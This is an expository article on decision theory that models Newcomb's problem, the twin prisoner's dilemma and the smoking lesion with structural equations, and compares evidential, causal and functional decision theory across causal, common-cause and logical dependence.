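# Structural equation models of dependence between decision-makers: causal, common-cause and logical dependence

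## The decision problems and the equations used to model them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. Its standard advice is to take the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. That leaves open which probability to use. An agent could use the chance of an outcome among people who in fact perform the act, or the chance of the outcome if something from outside made her perform it. The two are usually the same, but they differ when something she cares about is correlated with her act without being an effect of it, as other people's choices often are. Two people's choices can match because one affects the other, because something earlier shaped both, or because both people carry out the same computation (logical dependence).

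Structural equation models are a notation for distinguishing such cases. Econometricians and social scientists have used linear versions for almost a century, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the general form. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, urged decision theorists to adopt these models. He objected that they treat causal diagrams as aids to intuition rather than as mathematical objects, and argue over which theory performs best without defining good performance.

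### Three stories

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands in front of a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed her choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the guess was one-boxing. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time and has left before the agent chooses.

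Nearly everyone who one-boxes finds the million and nearly everyone who two-boxes finds the opaque box empty, which seems a strong reason to take one box. But the million is already there or it isn't, and either way both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents the case as a conflict between two principles that people otherwise accept, the principle of maximising expected utility and the dominance principle, which is to prefer an act that does better whatever the state of the world.

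The prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin replaces the predictor with a second chooser. The agent and her twin are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. They reason the same way, and both know it. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If A stands for the agent's act and B for the other party's choice or prediction, the same table gives the agent's winnings in both problems.

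| | B: predictor expects one-boxing, or twin cooperates | B: predictor expects two-boxing, or twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| A: take one box, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A: take two boxes, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two problems share a table because, as Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and may also receive $1 million, but nothing she does now affects whether she gets the million. In the dilemma, she gets it if and only if her partner leaves his thousand, whereas in Newcomb's problem she gets it if and only if the predictor expects her to leave hers. Lewis closed this gap by arguing that a prediction need not come before the act, as long as the act has no effect on it, and that nobody needs to form a belief about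 what the agent will do. A simulation is enough, in which a replica of the agent faces a replica of her predicament and either takes the thousand or leaves it. The other prisoner can serve as such a replica, though perhaps a poor one.

Let q be the probability the agent, A, assigns to B's choice matching hers, and assume for simplicity that q is the same whichever act she performs. Conditional on leaving the thousand, she expects q × $1,000,000, and conditional on taking it, she expects (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Leaving it has the higher expected value if q exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. (At 99% the figures are $990,000 and $11,000.) The puzzle therefore does not require a highly accurate predictor, and Lewis thought ordinary prisoner's dilemmas were the most down-to-earth Newcomb problems available. He thought it rational to take the thousand however alike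 the two partners are, which is why he called defecting "ratting".

The smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, has only one decision-maker. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer but is correlated with it, because an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. The agent can neither detect nor affect the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The lesion is a common cause, meaning a variable that affects two others and so makes them correlate without either affecting the other. Most people who hear the story think she should smoke, so it is a useful case for introducing the equations before applying them to more contested problems.

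### The lesion as a set of equations

A structural equation is a one-way equation that gives the value of a variable in terms of its direct causes and an error term. The error term represents everything outside the model that affects the variable; despite its name, it doesn't refer to a mistake. A structural equation model is a set of such equations, one per variable, with a probability distribution over the error terms.

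The lesion story has four variables. L is 1 if a person has the lesion, A is 1 if she smokes, and C is 1 if she gets cancer; each is otherwise 0. U is her utility. N with a subscript denotes an error term.

```
L := f_L(N_L)
A := f_A(L, N_A)
C := f_C(L, N_C)
U := 1,000 × A + 1,000,000 × (1 − C)
```

N_L represents whatever causes the lesion, and N_A represents everything besides the lesion that affects whether a person smokes, such as her friends or the price of cigarettes. The functions f can take any form. Utility has no error term because the story specifies it exactly, though Sjölander includes one, since people may differ in how much they enjoy a cigarette.

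Omitting A from the equation for C amounts to assuming that smoking has no direct effect on cancer. Sjölander's version of the problem includes smoking in that equation, to allow for the possibility that it harms some people. A causal diagram shows only which variables appear in each equation. An arrow runs from one variable to another exactly when the first appears in the equation for the second.

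The sign ":=" marks the direction of causation, which runs from the right-hand side of a structural equation to the left. Structural equations therefore cannot be rearranged the way y = 2x can be rewritten as x = y/2. For example, curing a patient's cancer would change C but not the lesion.

Modellers usually also assume that the error terms are statistically independent of one another. If they are, any correlation between variables in the model must come from the equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the precise result, which Pearl and Thomas Verma proved. If the error terms are independent and there are no causal loops, then once the values of a variable's direct causes are known, only the variables it affects can carry further information about it. In the lesion model, someone who knows whether a person has the lesion learns nothing more about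 her cancer risk from seeing her smoke.

Independence sounds like far too much to ask. Suppose that growing up in a house full of smoke makes people likelier to smoke and also, lesion or no lesion, likelier to get cancer. In the four equations above, the childhood home has nowhere to go except the error terms, and it belongs in both N_A and N_C. The two then rise and fall together and the assumption fails. Sjölander's remedy is to promote the omitted common cause to a variable, W, with an equation of its own:

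```
W := f_W(N_W)
L := f_L(N_L)
A := f_A(W, L, N_A)
C := f_C(W, L, N_C)
```

The equation for U stays as it was. The home no longer hides in the error terms, and what remains in N_A and N_C may reasonably count as independent, provided that W covers every common cause of smoking and cancer other than the lesion. (A modeller who suspects a common cause but cannot name it may leave the error terms dependent, and draw a double-headed arrow between the two variables as a warning.)

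Leaving the lesion L out of the original model distorts it badly, because A then depends on N_A alone and C on N_C alone. In the worked example below, half the population smokes and half gets cancer, so independent error terms would imply that 25% do both, while the actual figure is 44.6%.

### Changing one equation

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. It can change the effects of X but not its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gas grill on which the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the gas on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If someone overrides this mechanism and sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare, but the gas stays on high because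 the flame does not appear in the equation for the gas level.

To do the same for the lesion, the functions need numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares supply the cancer rates of 99% and 1%. They do not specify how common the lesion is or how many people smoke, so the figures here are chosen for the example: half the people have the lesion, and 90% of them smoke, against 10% of the rest. If each error term is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others, these equations produce the right rates:

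```
L := 1 if N_L < 0.5, otherwise 0
A := 1 if N_A < 0.1 + 0.8 × L, otherwise 0
C := 1 if N_C < 0.01 + 0.98 × L, otherwise 0
U := 1,000 × A + 1,000,000 × (1 − C)
```

Sjölander proposes treating an individual agent as one set of values for the error terms, since those values determine everything else about her. For example, a woman with N_L = 0.3, N_A = 0.7 and N_C = 0.4 has the lesion, because 0.3 is below 0.5. The lesion raises her threshold for smoking to 0.9, and 0.7 is below that, so she smokes. Her threshold for cancer is 0.99, and 0.4 is below that, so she also gets cancer. Her utility is 1,000.

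The intervention do(A = 0) replaces the equation for A with A := 0. The equation for L and the value of N_L are unchanged, so she still has the lesion. The equation for C contains only L and N_C, which are also unchanged, so she still gets cancer. Her utility falls to 0 because she loses the pleasure of smoking without avoiding cancer. The intervention do(A = 1) would have changed nothing, because she was going to smoke anyway. Sjölander uses the statisticians' term "consistency" for the property that setting a variable to the value it would have taken anyway leaves everything else unchanged.

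### Conditioning and intervening

The two main decision theories differ in which of these operations they use to evaluate an act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility when the act is set by intervention. In symbols, with the sums running over the possible values u of utility:

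```
EDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | A = a)     = Σ u × P(U = u | A = a)
CDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | do(A = a)) = Σ u × P(U = u | do(A = a))
```

Both formulas average utility over the error terms, which is to say over agents, but they include different agents. The EDT formula, E(U | A = 1), averages over only the people whose error terms lead them to smoke. The CDT formula, E(U | do(A = 1)), averages over everybody, after replacing each person's smoking equation with A = 1. Unlike the CDT formula, the EDT formula is therefore undefined for an act with probability zero, because there is nobody to average over.

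The example's population has four groups. A person with the lesion survives with probability 0.01, which is worth 10,000 to her, and a person without it survives with probability 0.99, worth 990,000. Smoking adds 1,000 in either case.

| Group | Share of the population | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion, smokes | 45% | 11,000 |
| Lesion, refrains | 5% | 10,000 |
| No lesion, smokes | 5% | 991,000 |
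| No lesion, refrains | 45% | 990,000 |

An agent who follows EDT looks at smokers and refrainers as they are. Nine smokers in ten have the lesion, and one refrainer in ten does:

```
E(U | A = 1) = 0.9 × 11,000 + 0.1 × 991,000 = 109,000
E(U | A = 0) = 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 990,000 = 892,000
```

She refrains, and by a huge margin. An agent who follows CDT sets A herself, which leaves the proportion of people with the lesion at one half whichever act she considers:

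```
E(U | do(A = 1)) = 0.5 × 11,000 + 0.5 × 991,000 = 501,000
E(U | do(A = 0)) = 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 990,000 = 500,000
```

She smokes, and the margin is 1,000, which is the value of smoking itself. Smoking is better by that amount both for people with the lesion and for people without it. As the table shows, the other 784,000 came from conditioning, which makes smoking look disastrous only because the proportion of people with the lesion differs between smokers and non-smokers. Skyrms and Lewis each built a version of CDT directly on this observation. In their formulas, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them, one evaluates the act separately under each hypothesis about the factors it cannot influence, then averages the results using the unconditional probabilities of those hypotheses.

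The verdicts hardly depend on the invented percentages. CDT favors smoking by 1,000 whatever they are, and EDT favors refraining as long as the lesion rate is at least a little over a tenth of a percentage point higher among smokers than among refrainers. CDT and EDT also disagree in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a potassium deficiency, present 20% of the time, makes a woman named Cheryl likely both to eat bananas and to suffer migraines. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. Conditioning on her choice gives an expected utility of about −12 for eating the banana and −2.4 for abstaining, so EDT recommends abstaining. Intervening on her choice gives −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so CDT recommends eating.

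The population in the example does deserve suspicion. The 90% and 10% describe people whose smoking depends on the lesion, but an EDT agent with the beliefs above never smokes, whether or not she has the lesion. If everyone were like her, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. Sjölander similarly notes that in his own model, the lesion can affect smoking only if some people in the population follow neither decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call the problem "badly confused", since the agent has to be ignorant both of her own desires and of how she differs from the people in the statistics. If she notices that she craves a cigarette, and the lesion affects smoking only through the craving, then she already knows everything about the lesion that she could learn from her act. Smoking is then no further evidence of the lesion, so an EDT agent can smoke. The philosopher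 Ellery Eells defended EDT along these lines (the "tickle defence"). The example is therefore a weak argument against EDT, but it illustrates the difference between conditioning and intervening just as well.

Yudkowsky and Soares, following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, use the same probability distribution for the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem and change only the labels, so the lesion becomes a disposition to two-box and cancer becomes an empty box. A standard EDT agent refrains from smoking and one-boxes, while a CDT agent smokes and two-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a test that distinguishes the two problems. A CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to one-box that took effect before the prediction, but would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke that took effect before any cancer developed. In the equations, the commitment to one-box affects both A and B,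 while the commitment not to smoke affects A but not C.

The agent and her formula are the same in both offers. The difference from the original Newcomb problem is what goes inside the do( ). In CDT as usually defined, this is the act, though some philosophers doubt that a deliberating agent may treat her own act as an intervention. But a modeller can also write equations for the act's causes: the decision theory the agent follows, the rule that maps her observations to acts, and the output of the function that her reasoning computes. The do( ) could be applied to any of these instead, and when the other party's choice depends on one of them, the best act can change with the variable chosen. This leaves open which variable a decision-maker sets when she decides.

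## Three kinds of dependence written as equations

Let A and B each be 1 or 0. For a chooser, 1 means one-boxing or cooperating, and for a predictor, it means expecting one-boxing. Suppose each is equally likely to be 1 or 0, and they match 99% of the time. Two or three equations can produce this pattern through direct influence, a common cause or a shared computation.

### Same records, different interventions

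In the direct model, the predictor cheats by watching from behind a curtain while the agent chooses. She then fills the opaque box, misreading the choice one time in a hundred. N_A is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and N_B is 1 with probability 1%.

```
A := N_A
B := A if N_B = 0, otherwise 1 − A
```

If the agent knows that the predictor looks first, there is no puzzle. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) points out that any decision theorist would then take only the opaque box.

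In the common-cause model, the agent's upbringing, C, determines her choice. The predictor relies on a record of her upbringing, and this record is wrong one time in a hundred. The noise term N_C is a fair coin toss.

```
C := N_C
A := C
B := C if N_B = 0, otherwise 1 − C
```

In the shared-function model, the predictor runs a copy of the agent's reasoning on a machine that makes an error one time in a hundred. F is the output of the function that the agent and the copy both compute, and N_F again takes each of its two values with probability 1/2.

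```
F := N_F
A := F
B := F if N_B = 0, otherwise 1 − F
```

In every model, A and B are both 1 with probability 49.5% and both 0 with probability 49.5%, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.5%. No one can therefore tell from a list of choices and predictions, however long, which model produced it. Different structural models can permit the same distribution over the observed variables, which Miao (2023), in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, offers as a formal version of the saying that correlation does not imply causation.

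Intervening on A distinguishes the direct model from the other two. Under do(A = 1), the first equation of the direct model becomes A := 1, and B copies the new value 99% of the time. In the other two models, the same intervention cuts A off from C or F, but C or F keeps its even odds, and B still follows it.

| Chance that B = 1 | Direct | Common cause | Shared function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the observation A = 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
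| Under do(A = 1) | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Under do(A = 0) | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Under do(C = 1) or do(F = 1) | no such variable | 99% | 99% |

The last two columns are identical because the common-cause model and the shared-function model have the same equations, with one letter changed, and the same graph, in which two arrows lead from a variable at the top to A and B. The models differ only in what the top variable stands for, which is not part of the mathematics.

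### What the top variable stands for

The agent's parents could, without contradiction, have moved abroad when she was two and given her a different upbringing. F, however, has only one possible value, because it stands for the output of a fully specified computation. Yudkowsky distinguishes such a computation, for example 678 × 987, which has the same output wherever and whenever it is run, from an algorithm such as "multiply", whose output varies with its input. F is therefore a logical variable, and its even odds reflect only the modeller's ignorance of the answer. N_F is an error term in name only, because nothing affects the computation's output.

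This puts a condition on the claim that the models fit the same records. Suppose that one agent and one copy of her face the same problem a thousand times, with their memories wiped in between. F never varies, so A never varies either, and the record contains no correlation at all. To get the 49.5% figures out of actual records, one would need many different agents, each with her own copy. But which function an agent computes is a physical fact about her, which could have been otherwise, so across that population it works as an ordinary common cause. Sjölander's reading of the error terms, as a population of agents, therefore suits C and not F. For a single pair, the odds on F can only be somebody's degrees of belief. (Sjölander's framework has room for these, since he adds a variable for the agent's own model of her situation and keeps it apart from the true distribution.)

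Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to show which correlations they think a decision-maker should take into account. In their example, two calculators on opposite sides of the world compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be nearly sure that the other shows the same, with some doubt because a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relationship "subjunctive dependence", meaning that the behaviour of both machines depends on the function they both compute. The term also covers ordinary causal dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down a calculator's display, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different.

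Their example of a correlation that does not count is that the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The scribe's note is B in the direct model, and the two sums are A and B in the shared-function model. The two colours have separate equations and error terms, with nothing in common.

The matching sums could be attributed to a common cause, because any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same events, such as the invention of the transistor. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by placing the calculators on opposite sides of the universe, where humans and aliens have discovered arithmetic independently. The outputs still match, though the calculators share no relevant history. This is a good reply to the claim that shared history explains every such match. It doesn't answer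 the objection that each calculator's physical make-up fully accounts for its own output, so that two separate physical explanations are enough and F adds nothing.

### What the physical graph leaves out

Yudkowsky argues against that position in his earlier paper. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are set to multiply 678 by 987 and show the result at the same moment, so that no signal can pass between them in time. Before then, someone inspects both machines transistor by transistor and satisfies herself that they will multiply correctly, but she does not do the multiplication. A reliable source tells her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she considers the two equally likely. She now knows everything physical that bears on either display, and she is still almost certain that the displays will match.

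With A and B as the two displays, S_A and S_B as the starting states of the machines, and K as the factory that built both, Yudkowsky's graph corresponds to these equations:

```
K   := f_K(N_K)
S_A := g_A(K)
S_B := g_B(K)
F   := N_F
A   := f_A(F, S_A)
B   := f_B(F, S_B)
```

A modeller who distrusts logical variables will want to delete F and let K do the work. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, shows why that fails, using imaginary multiplying machines built by Mayan engineers and by mapmakers in Song dynasty China, who have never heard of one another. Let K now include every shared physical influence anyone can think of. Without F, each display depends only on the state of its own machine, so the probability of any combination of values is:

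```
P(a, b, s_A, s_B) = Σ_k P(a | s_A) × P(b | s_B) × P(s_A | k) × P(s_B | k) × P(k)
                  = P(a | s_A) × P(b | s_B) × P(s_A, s_B)
```

Dividing both sides by P(s_A, s_B) gives:

```
P(a, b | s_A, s_B) = P(a | s_A) × P(b | s_B)
```

In the graph without F, the displays are independent once the modeller knows the states. Enlarging K does not change this, because K affects the displays only through the states, which she has already inspected. The graph therefore gives a probability of 50% × 50% = 25% that both machines show 669186, and a probability of only 50% that they agree.

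Anyone who bet on those figures would lose money. One ticket pays $100 if the machine in Mongolia shows 669186 and the one on Neptune shows 669168. The graph without F implies that this ticket is worth $25, but it can pay only if a machine breaks. Another ticket pays $2.10 if the machine in Mongolia shows 669186 or the one on Neptune shows 669168. One of these must happen if both machines work, so the ticket is a bargain at $2, but the graph without F implies that it is worth less than $1.60. Putting F back in the graph corrects both prices.

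Suppose instead that a person in Mongolia and a person on Neptune each receive an envelope containing the result of the same die roll, and that each then rolls a die of their own and announces the total. The totals are correlated because the envelopes match. But someone who has read the number in the envelope learns nothing more about the Mongolia total by hearing the Neptune total. Full knowledge of the shared physical facts removes the correlation here, unlike in the case of the two multiplications.

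Some statisticians would object that the product of two numbers is not a random quantity and so has no probability. Yudkowsky replies that the same is true of many things people call random. If a churning barrel holds 30 red balls and 10 white ones, physics may determine which ball comes out next, but 75% is still the right probability of red for someone who can't do the physics. Someone who has to bet on the product also needs a number to weigh the stakes with, even if she doesn't call it a probability.

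A stronger reply is that the correlation vanishes as soon as the modeller does the multiplication. Once she knows that 678 × 987 is 669186, she expects that number on both screens, and she learns nothing about one by looking at the other. Stray radiation might still cause an error on one screen, but independently of the other. Yudkowsky accepts this reply. He presents F as a way to reason without knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs, and an agent who knew them all would not need it. He also warns against reading the arrows from F to the screens as a claim that a Platonic number acts on the physical world. In his view, our uncertainty about computations is what behaves in a "causelike" way.

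The reply proves less than it seems to, because learning the value of an ordinary common cause, such as the smoking lesion, also removes the correlation it produced. The difference is that a modeller needs outside evidence to learn about the agent's upbringing but can work out the product from what she already knows. A person choosing an act, unlike a person checking a sum, cannot look up the output of her own reasoning before she decides, because deciding consists of reaching that output.

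However, the argument from the two calculators is about conditioning, or what a modeller should expect to see on one screen after seeing the other. It gives her good reason to include F when she calculates probabilities, but it does not show that she can make sense of do(F = 669168), where she must say what the screens would show if the product were a different number from the one it is.

The boundary between C and F is also not perfectly sharp. Altair points out that if the universe is deterministic, all uncertainty might count as uncertainty about what the laws of physics imply, and lists where to draw the line as an open problem. Even then, one difference would remain, because deriving the agent's upbringing from the laws also requires a starting state of the universe, while calculating the product of 678 and 987 does not. That starting state could have been different without contradiction.

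### Twins with the same source code

The psychological twins of the prisoner's dilemma are harder to classify than the calculators because the twins have a shared origin. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) treats the twins as computer programs. The agent can see that her opponent has the same source code, and she knows that the code will compile into the same decision rule for both. A decision rule maps what an agent may observe to what she does. The agent can find out what her rule does only by deciding.

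MacDermott and colleagues argue that a causal model must specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. People usually leave this out because it is obvious from the story. It isn't obvious for a twin's decision rule, and there are two reasonable ways to specify it. Let S be the source code, and let R_A and R_B be the decision rules of the agent and her twin.

On the physical reading, to intervene on R_A is to tamper with the compiled program on the agent's own machine. The code is a common cause of the two rules:

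```
S   := N_S
R_A := g(S)
R_B := g(S)
A   := R_A
B   := R_B
```

Setting R_A to "cooperate" changes A and leaves the twin alone. On the logical reading, to intervene on R_A is to change how this source code compiles wherever anyone compiles it. The twin's program comes from the same code, so it changes too:

```
R_A := N_R
R_B := R_A
A   := R_A
B   := R_B
```

Now the same intervention makes both of them cooperate. Setting the act A by itself still has no effect on B under either reading.

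The physical reading treats S as an ordinary common cause, a file that the programmer could have written differently. For many purposes this is enough, and a modeller doesn't need logical dependence. An outsider who doesn't know which program the twins are running can explain the match between them by S alone. S is not enough for an agent who has read the code but hasn't yet worked out what it does in this situation. She knows the value of S, so by the argument from the two calculators, the physical graph implies no remaining correlation between her choice and her twin's. Yet she still expects her twin to do whatever she does. She is unsure of the value of g at S, which is a fact about a computation. S stands for which program the twins have, and F for what that program returns. Real twins will usually share both, so the two are easy to confuse.

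In the logical reading, the arrow runs from the agent's rule to her twin's, but the twin, drawing her own graph, would point it the other way. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could let each rule affect the other, but they choose to draw the situation from one agent's point of view. The shared-function model avoids this asymmetry by placing F above both twins, so neither has to be upstream of the other. The intervention do(R_A = 1) in the logical model has the same results as do(F = 1) in the shared-function model.

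The two readings also differ in whether an experiment could test them. A researcher could test the physical reading by swapping the compiled programs on randomly chosen machines and watching what the twins on the other machines do. Testing the logical reading would require her to make a given piece of code return something other than what it returns, which she cannot do. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to discover the effects of a logical intervention by observation. They call this an epistemic problem for functional decision theory, the rule that an agent should choose the output of its decision function that has the best expected result when that output is set.

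Some philosophers prefer to treat copies in purely causal terms. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) distinguishes predictors who use statistical patterns, such as links between people's choices and their age, grades or place of birth, from predictors who simulate the chooser's thoughts. He thinks a statistical predictor could be built today and, though far from perfect, would be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Against such a predictor he recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does in the common-cause model. He argues that only a simulation could be almost perfectly accurate. He also argues that if a functionalist view of consciousness is right, the simulated person would be conscious, so a participant couldn't tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice affects what goes into the box, so CDT can recommend taking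 only one.

This approach turns part of the shared-function case into the direct model, with uncertainty about which of two choosers one is. It uses no logical variables, so it will appeal to anyone who distrusts them. But it works only where the copy's choice affects the original's reward and the copy has a point of view. The two calculators have no point of view, so the approach doesn't apply to them. In the twin's dilemma, the agent gains nothing by wondering which twin she is, since neither twin's act affects the other's. Neal therefore recommends defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

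### Variables that nobody can set separately

The logical reading conflicts with a basic rule about structural equations. A modeller may intervene on several variables at once, in any combination, so each variable must in principle be able to take any of its values whatever values the others take. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give the example of Martha, who says "hello" loudly. If one variable represents whether she says "hello" and another represents whether she says it loudly, an intervention could set the first to "no" and the second to "yes", which is meaningless. They conclude that different variables should not represent logically related events, and doubt that any careful modeller would choose such variables.

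A and B pass this test as long as they stand for physical acts, because a guard could push the agent's hand onto one button and the twin's onto the other. On the logical reading, R_A and R_B fail it. Both stand for what the same piece of code does, so do(R_A = 1, R_B = 0) makes no more sense than Martha saying a loud "hello" without saying "hello". The equations still imply that, under this intervention, the agent cooperates and her twin defects.

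Halpern and Hitchcock's usual remedy is to choose better variables. In one of their examples, a train reaches a station by either of two tracks. "The train is on the left track" and "the train is on the right track" are a bad pair, because it can't be on both, but "the left track is blocked" and "the right track is blocked" are independent. The corresponding remedy for the twins is to merge R_A and R_B into the single variable F. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, draw such a graph for an opponent who either mirrors the agent's algorithm or does the reverse, depending on a random variable X:

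```
A := F
B := F if X = 1, otherwise 1 − F
```

Merging works well here because there is one algorithm and the opponent's link to it is simple. Soares and Fallenstein want a graph that relates the agent's algorithm to every other algorithm, including those of opponents who have only an imperfect model of her. They admit it is unclear how to encode these logical relations, or how a change to one variable should spread to the rest.

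A more general remedy is to keep the related variables and state the relation between them separately from the causal equations. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, do this for cases outside decision theory. Suppose, as a simplification, that total cholesterol is the sum of just two kinds, HDL ("good") and LDL ("bad"). Nobody can then set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, but an ordinary structural equation model allows this intervention. Beckers and colleagues add a list of permitted combinations of values, called constraints, and accept only solutions of the equations that are on the list. They also let some variables have no causal equation, so that the constraints alone determine them.

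This alone is not enough, as their example of temperature and heatstroke shows. TC is the temperature in Celsius, TF is the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and a patient gets heatstroke if TC is at least 40. The weather sets TC to 35. TF has no equation of its own, but the constraint TF = 1.8 × TC + 32 makes it 95. Setting TC to 40 correctly raises TF to 104 and gives the patient heatstroke. But setting TF to 104 leaves the equation for TC in place, so TC is still 35. The constraint rules out that combination, so there is no solution, and any claim about the result is vacuously true, including that the patient stays well.

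Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce a second operation, which disconnects a variable from its equation without giving it a new value. If one disconnects TC and sets TF to 104, the constraint forces TC to 40 and the patient gets heatstroke. Often one can choose which variables to disconnect, and the choice affects the result. If a doctor raises total cholesterol and disconnects only LDL, LDL rises by the full amount, but if she disconnects all the components, they can take any values that add up to the new total, so the intervention is ambiguous. Similarly, a point on a plane that is moved to a new horizontal position can slide sideways, move along the line joining it to the origin, or swing around the origin, depending on which coordinates one disconnects.

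This scheme fits the twins well. R_A has an equation, R_B has none, and the constraint R_A = R_B links them. Each act follows from its own rule by an ordinary causal equation, which can include 1% noise. Setting R_A to 1 therefore also sets R_B to 1, and B then follows from R_B. To intervene on the twin's rule instead, one disconnects R_A and sets R_B. Because the constraint is symmetrical, one need not decide which rule is causally prior. The intervention do(R_A = 1, R_B = 0) makes no sense for the twins, and it has no solution because it violates the constraint.

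The constraints do not define what a different output would mean. One constraint is that the machines in Mongolia and on Neptune compute the same product, but 678 × 987 = 669186 is also a constraint. If the modeller includes the second, do(F = 669168) has no solution. Disconnecting variables doesn't help, because the constraint itself, rather than any equation, rules out the new value. For the intervention to mean anything, she has to keep the constraint that the copies agree and leave out the one that states what they return, although both are equally certain. She can do this because the formalism allows any list of constraints, but it provides no reason to drop one mathematical truth and keep another.

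The modeller faces the same choice if she removes intervention from the foundations, as Miao does. In his account, structural equations only specify some variables as functions of others. One variable determines another if no two possible states of the world agree on the first and differ on the second, and an intervention is one more variable that can override the usual function. But if arithmetic holds in every possible state, F is the same in all of them, so every variable determines F, including the colour of the calculator in Tokyo. To avoid this, she has to allow states in which 678 × 987 is 669168. Yudkowsky, citing the philosopher Max Cresswell, calls them "impossible possible worlds".

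## Setting the act by intervention

On the usual view, a decision-maker sets her act when she decides. Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, expressed this view in terms of causal graphs and argued that much of the quarrel between causal and evidential theorists was misplaced. They thought both sides could follow the same rule, which is to maximise expected utility conditional on what one does. The sides differ because evidential theorists condition on the act, while causal theorists condition on an intervention that brings the act about.

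This intervention needs a variable of its own. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, lists the requirements: the variable must have a value for each act it can produce and another for leaving the act alone, and it must be independent of the act's other causes. Added to the common-cause model of Newcomb's problem, where C is the agent's upbringing, it gives these equations:

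```
C := N_C
I := N_I
A := C if I = none, otherwise I
B := C if N_B = 0, otherwise 1 − C
U := 1,000,000 × B + 1,000 × (1 − A)
```

Suppose I is nearly always "none". Then nearly everyone who takes one box does so because of her upbringing, and 99% of these people find the million. The few people with I = 1 also take one box, but they find the million no more often than the population as a whole, because I has no causes in the model and no effect on B, and so is independent of B.

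Pearl's do( ) gets the same result without the extra variable, by deleting the equation for A. do(A = 1) is then a supposition about the model, not an event that might occur in it. Stern notes in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* that one can translate between the two approaches. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that intervening is a kind of conditioning, in which one conditions on the act and its direct causes, then averages over those causes using their unconditional probabilities. For the smoking lesion, this gives a smoker a cancer risk of 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 1% = 50%, whereas conditioning on smoking alone gives 89.2%. Huber concludes that this version of CDT is a form of EDT, for an agent whose evidence includes that she brought about the act herself.

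This reconciles the theories rather too easily. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, points out that the theories no longer differ if each side may justify its probabilities however it likes. The dispute is then over whether an agent is entitled to the extra evidence.

### Two boxes for every p

Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Setting the act doesn't change p, so the calculation is short:

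```
E(U | do(A = 1)) = p × 1,000,000
E(U | do(A = 0)) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000
                 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000
```

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever the probability p that the box is full. If p is 99%, an agent expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $991,000 from two-boxing. If p is 1%, she expects $10,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing.

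The second pair of figures is the realistic one for her. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that anyone who can follow this reasoning, including the predictor, can see that a CDT agent will take both boxes. She should therefore expect an empty box, and she usually gets one. They report the standard defence, from the philosopher James Joyce, that the predictor rewards irrationality and that a rational agent is not to blame for being in such a situation. They agree that it would be unfair to pay people for following a particular theory, but answer that the predictor in Newcomb's problem pays anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision.

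### Whether a choice is an intervention

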